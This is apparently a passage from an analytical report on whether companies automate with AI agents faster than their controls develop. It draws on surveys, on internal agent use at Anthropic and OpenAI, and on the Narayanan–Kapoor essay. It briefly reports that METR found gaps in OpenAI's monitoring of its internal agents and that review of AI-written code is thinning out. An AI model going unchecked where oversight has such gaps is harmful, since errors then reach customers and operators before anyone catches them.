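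McKinsey's figures can't confirm or refute Gartner's claim because they count companies, not projects. A company that starts ten projects and cancels four still counts as scaling agents. The share of smaller companies scaling agents stayed at 22%, which could mean that little changed, or that about as many companies dropped their agents as began scaling new ones. Sinch found that 74% of business leaders had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent, but this is weak support for Gartner's claim because withdrawing one agent was enough to be counted.

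A cancelled project isn't necessarily a sign of haste. A firm that tries an agent on 50 tickets and drops it for misreading the refund policy has used its controls well, unlike one that cancels after a leak of customer records. Gartner's forecast counts both, as well as projects that worked perfectly but cost too much. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI. If a high share of projects do end by 2027, the total will be weak evidence about controls until someone finds out why each project ended.

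### AI companies and their own agents

The companies that build AI models have gone furthest in using them. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

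If carefully reading one engineer's daily code took 15 minutes in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take more than 11 hours. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line, but they can't be reading all of it as closely as before. Automated tests and other AI systems must now do most of the checking, or it isn't being done. Some of the extra code, such as one-off scripts, may need less checking.

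OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, nearly four times the cost of eight hours of work at $80 an hour.

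A doubling in seven months is very fast, but researchers still had to help with or redo more than half of these tasks. A 46% success rate is useful to a researcher who can recognize a failed experiment, but it is far too low for an agent issuing refunds. OpenAI's estimate also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they may hand over harder ones as the models improve.

OpenAI and Anthropic understand agents better than almost any of their customers, so their controls should be among the best. In October 2026, METR found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, and Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to improve security. Both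 companies therefore deployed agents widely before strengthening some of their controls.

AI companies are the clearest case of automation outrunning controls, but their experience may not apply much to a bank or a retailer. They face unusually close competition, get the newest models first and employ people who can repair what an agent breaks. Their experience seems most relevant to other software companies, which use the same coding agents and face some of the same competitive pressure.

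### Whether firms are moving too fast

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that firms adopt AI slowly, and with good reason, where mistakes have serious consequences. Complicated models can pass tests and then fail in use. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in an early warning.

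Narayanan and Kapoor add that organizations need time to change how they work. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because they first had to redesign their layouts around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to favor firms that keep control of their AI, since they think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. But the example covers only three companies, and Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its license, which suggests that regulation and the market together reward control more than it suggests that the market alone does.

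Much of the data fits their account. Most firms that use AI use it only to assist people, and the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* tightly restricted their agents because they didn't trust them. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes that Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper that recommends measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A McKinsey Global Institute report found that only about a quarter of respondents outside the best-performing companies had redesigned their workflows around AI, according to The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks*. Firms also seem to be adopting AI about as fast as they expected, whereas in a panicked rush they would probably have overshot their plans by more. In late 2025, just over 20% of US businesses expected to use AI within six months,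 and about 21% later did, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed.

But firms may be slow to adopt AI for reasons other than fear of failure. In the Chamber Foundation's survey of small-business workers, 47% named privacy or security as a barrier, but 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and 41% mentioned a lack of skills. A firm that has held off only because it doesn't know what to do with an agent might deploy one with no controls as soon as a vendor makes it easy.

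Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also out of date in reporting no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. AI now generates most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, and code that runs a large company's live systems is surely consequential.

People who think automation is outrunning controls can point to the jump from 27% to 40% at large companies, Amazon's admission that its safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and the gaps at the AI companies. They can also cite the pressure to hurry. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, reported by NDTV, 93% of business leaders thought organizations that scale agents within a year would gain a critical edge over competitors.

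*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that controls can also become inadequate in a firm that changes nothing, because reviewers' skills fade. The practitioners who said their attention had declined are some evidence of this, though they were only a quarter of respondents.

This side has no measurements showing that harm per task has increased. Vendors that sell governance tools or advice supply many of its statistics, and the most detailed accounts of failures come from a few companies. Agents may well cause more incidents than they did two years ago simply because there are many more of them.

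Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation of when safety suffers points to a third view, that firms automate some tasks too fast and others too slowly. They argue that companies cut corners on safety when somebody else bears the consequences, as US meatpackers and steamboat operators once did, and when customers can't trace the harm. People can easily blame a carmaker for crashes, but they struggle to link the harms of social media to a particular product. By the same logic, a shop will probably be more careful with refunds, which it pays for itself, than with wrong advice that customers never notice.

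AI adoption is uneven across industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of US businesses in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with around 14% in retail. Among McKinsey's respondents at technology companies, 31% reported scaling agents in software engineering, about three times the share for all industries. Agents are better at writing code than at stocking shelves, so these gaps don't prove that software firms are moving too fast or retailers too slowly. But average adoption across the economy can look modest while one kind of work is changing very quickly.

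*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk of each action. A firm that instead spreads its reviewers evenly over all its agents' work is likely to check harmless actions too much and dangerous ones too little.

This view fits the data best of the three, though partly because it is compatible with the widest range of results. To test it, surveys would have to ask about particular actions, such as refunding more than $1,000 or changing a live database, and about who checks them and when. General questions can mislead. If the online shop's employees reviewed all 10,000 of its agents' small refunds each month but none of the agents' 500 software changes, the shop could truthfully report that people check 95% of what its agents do.
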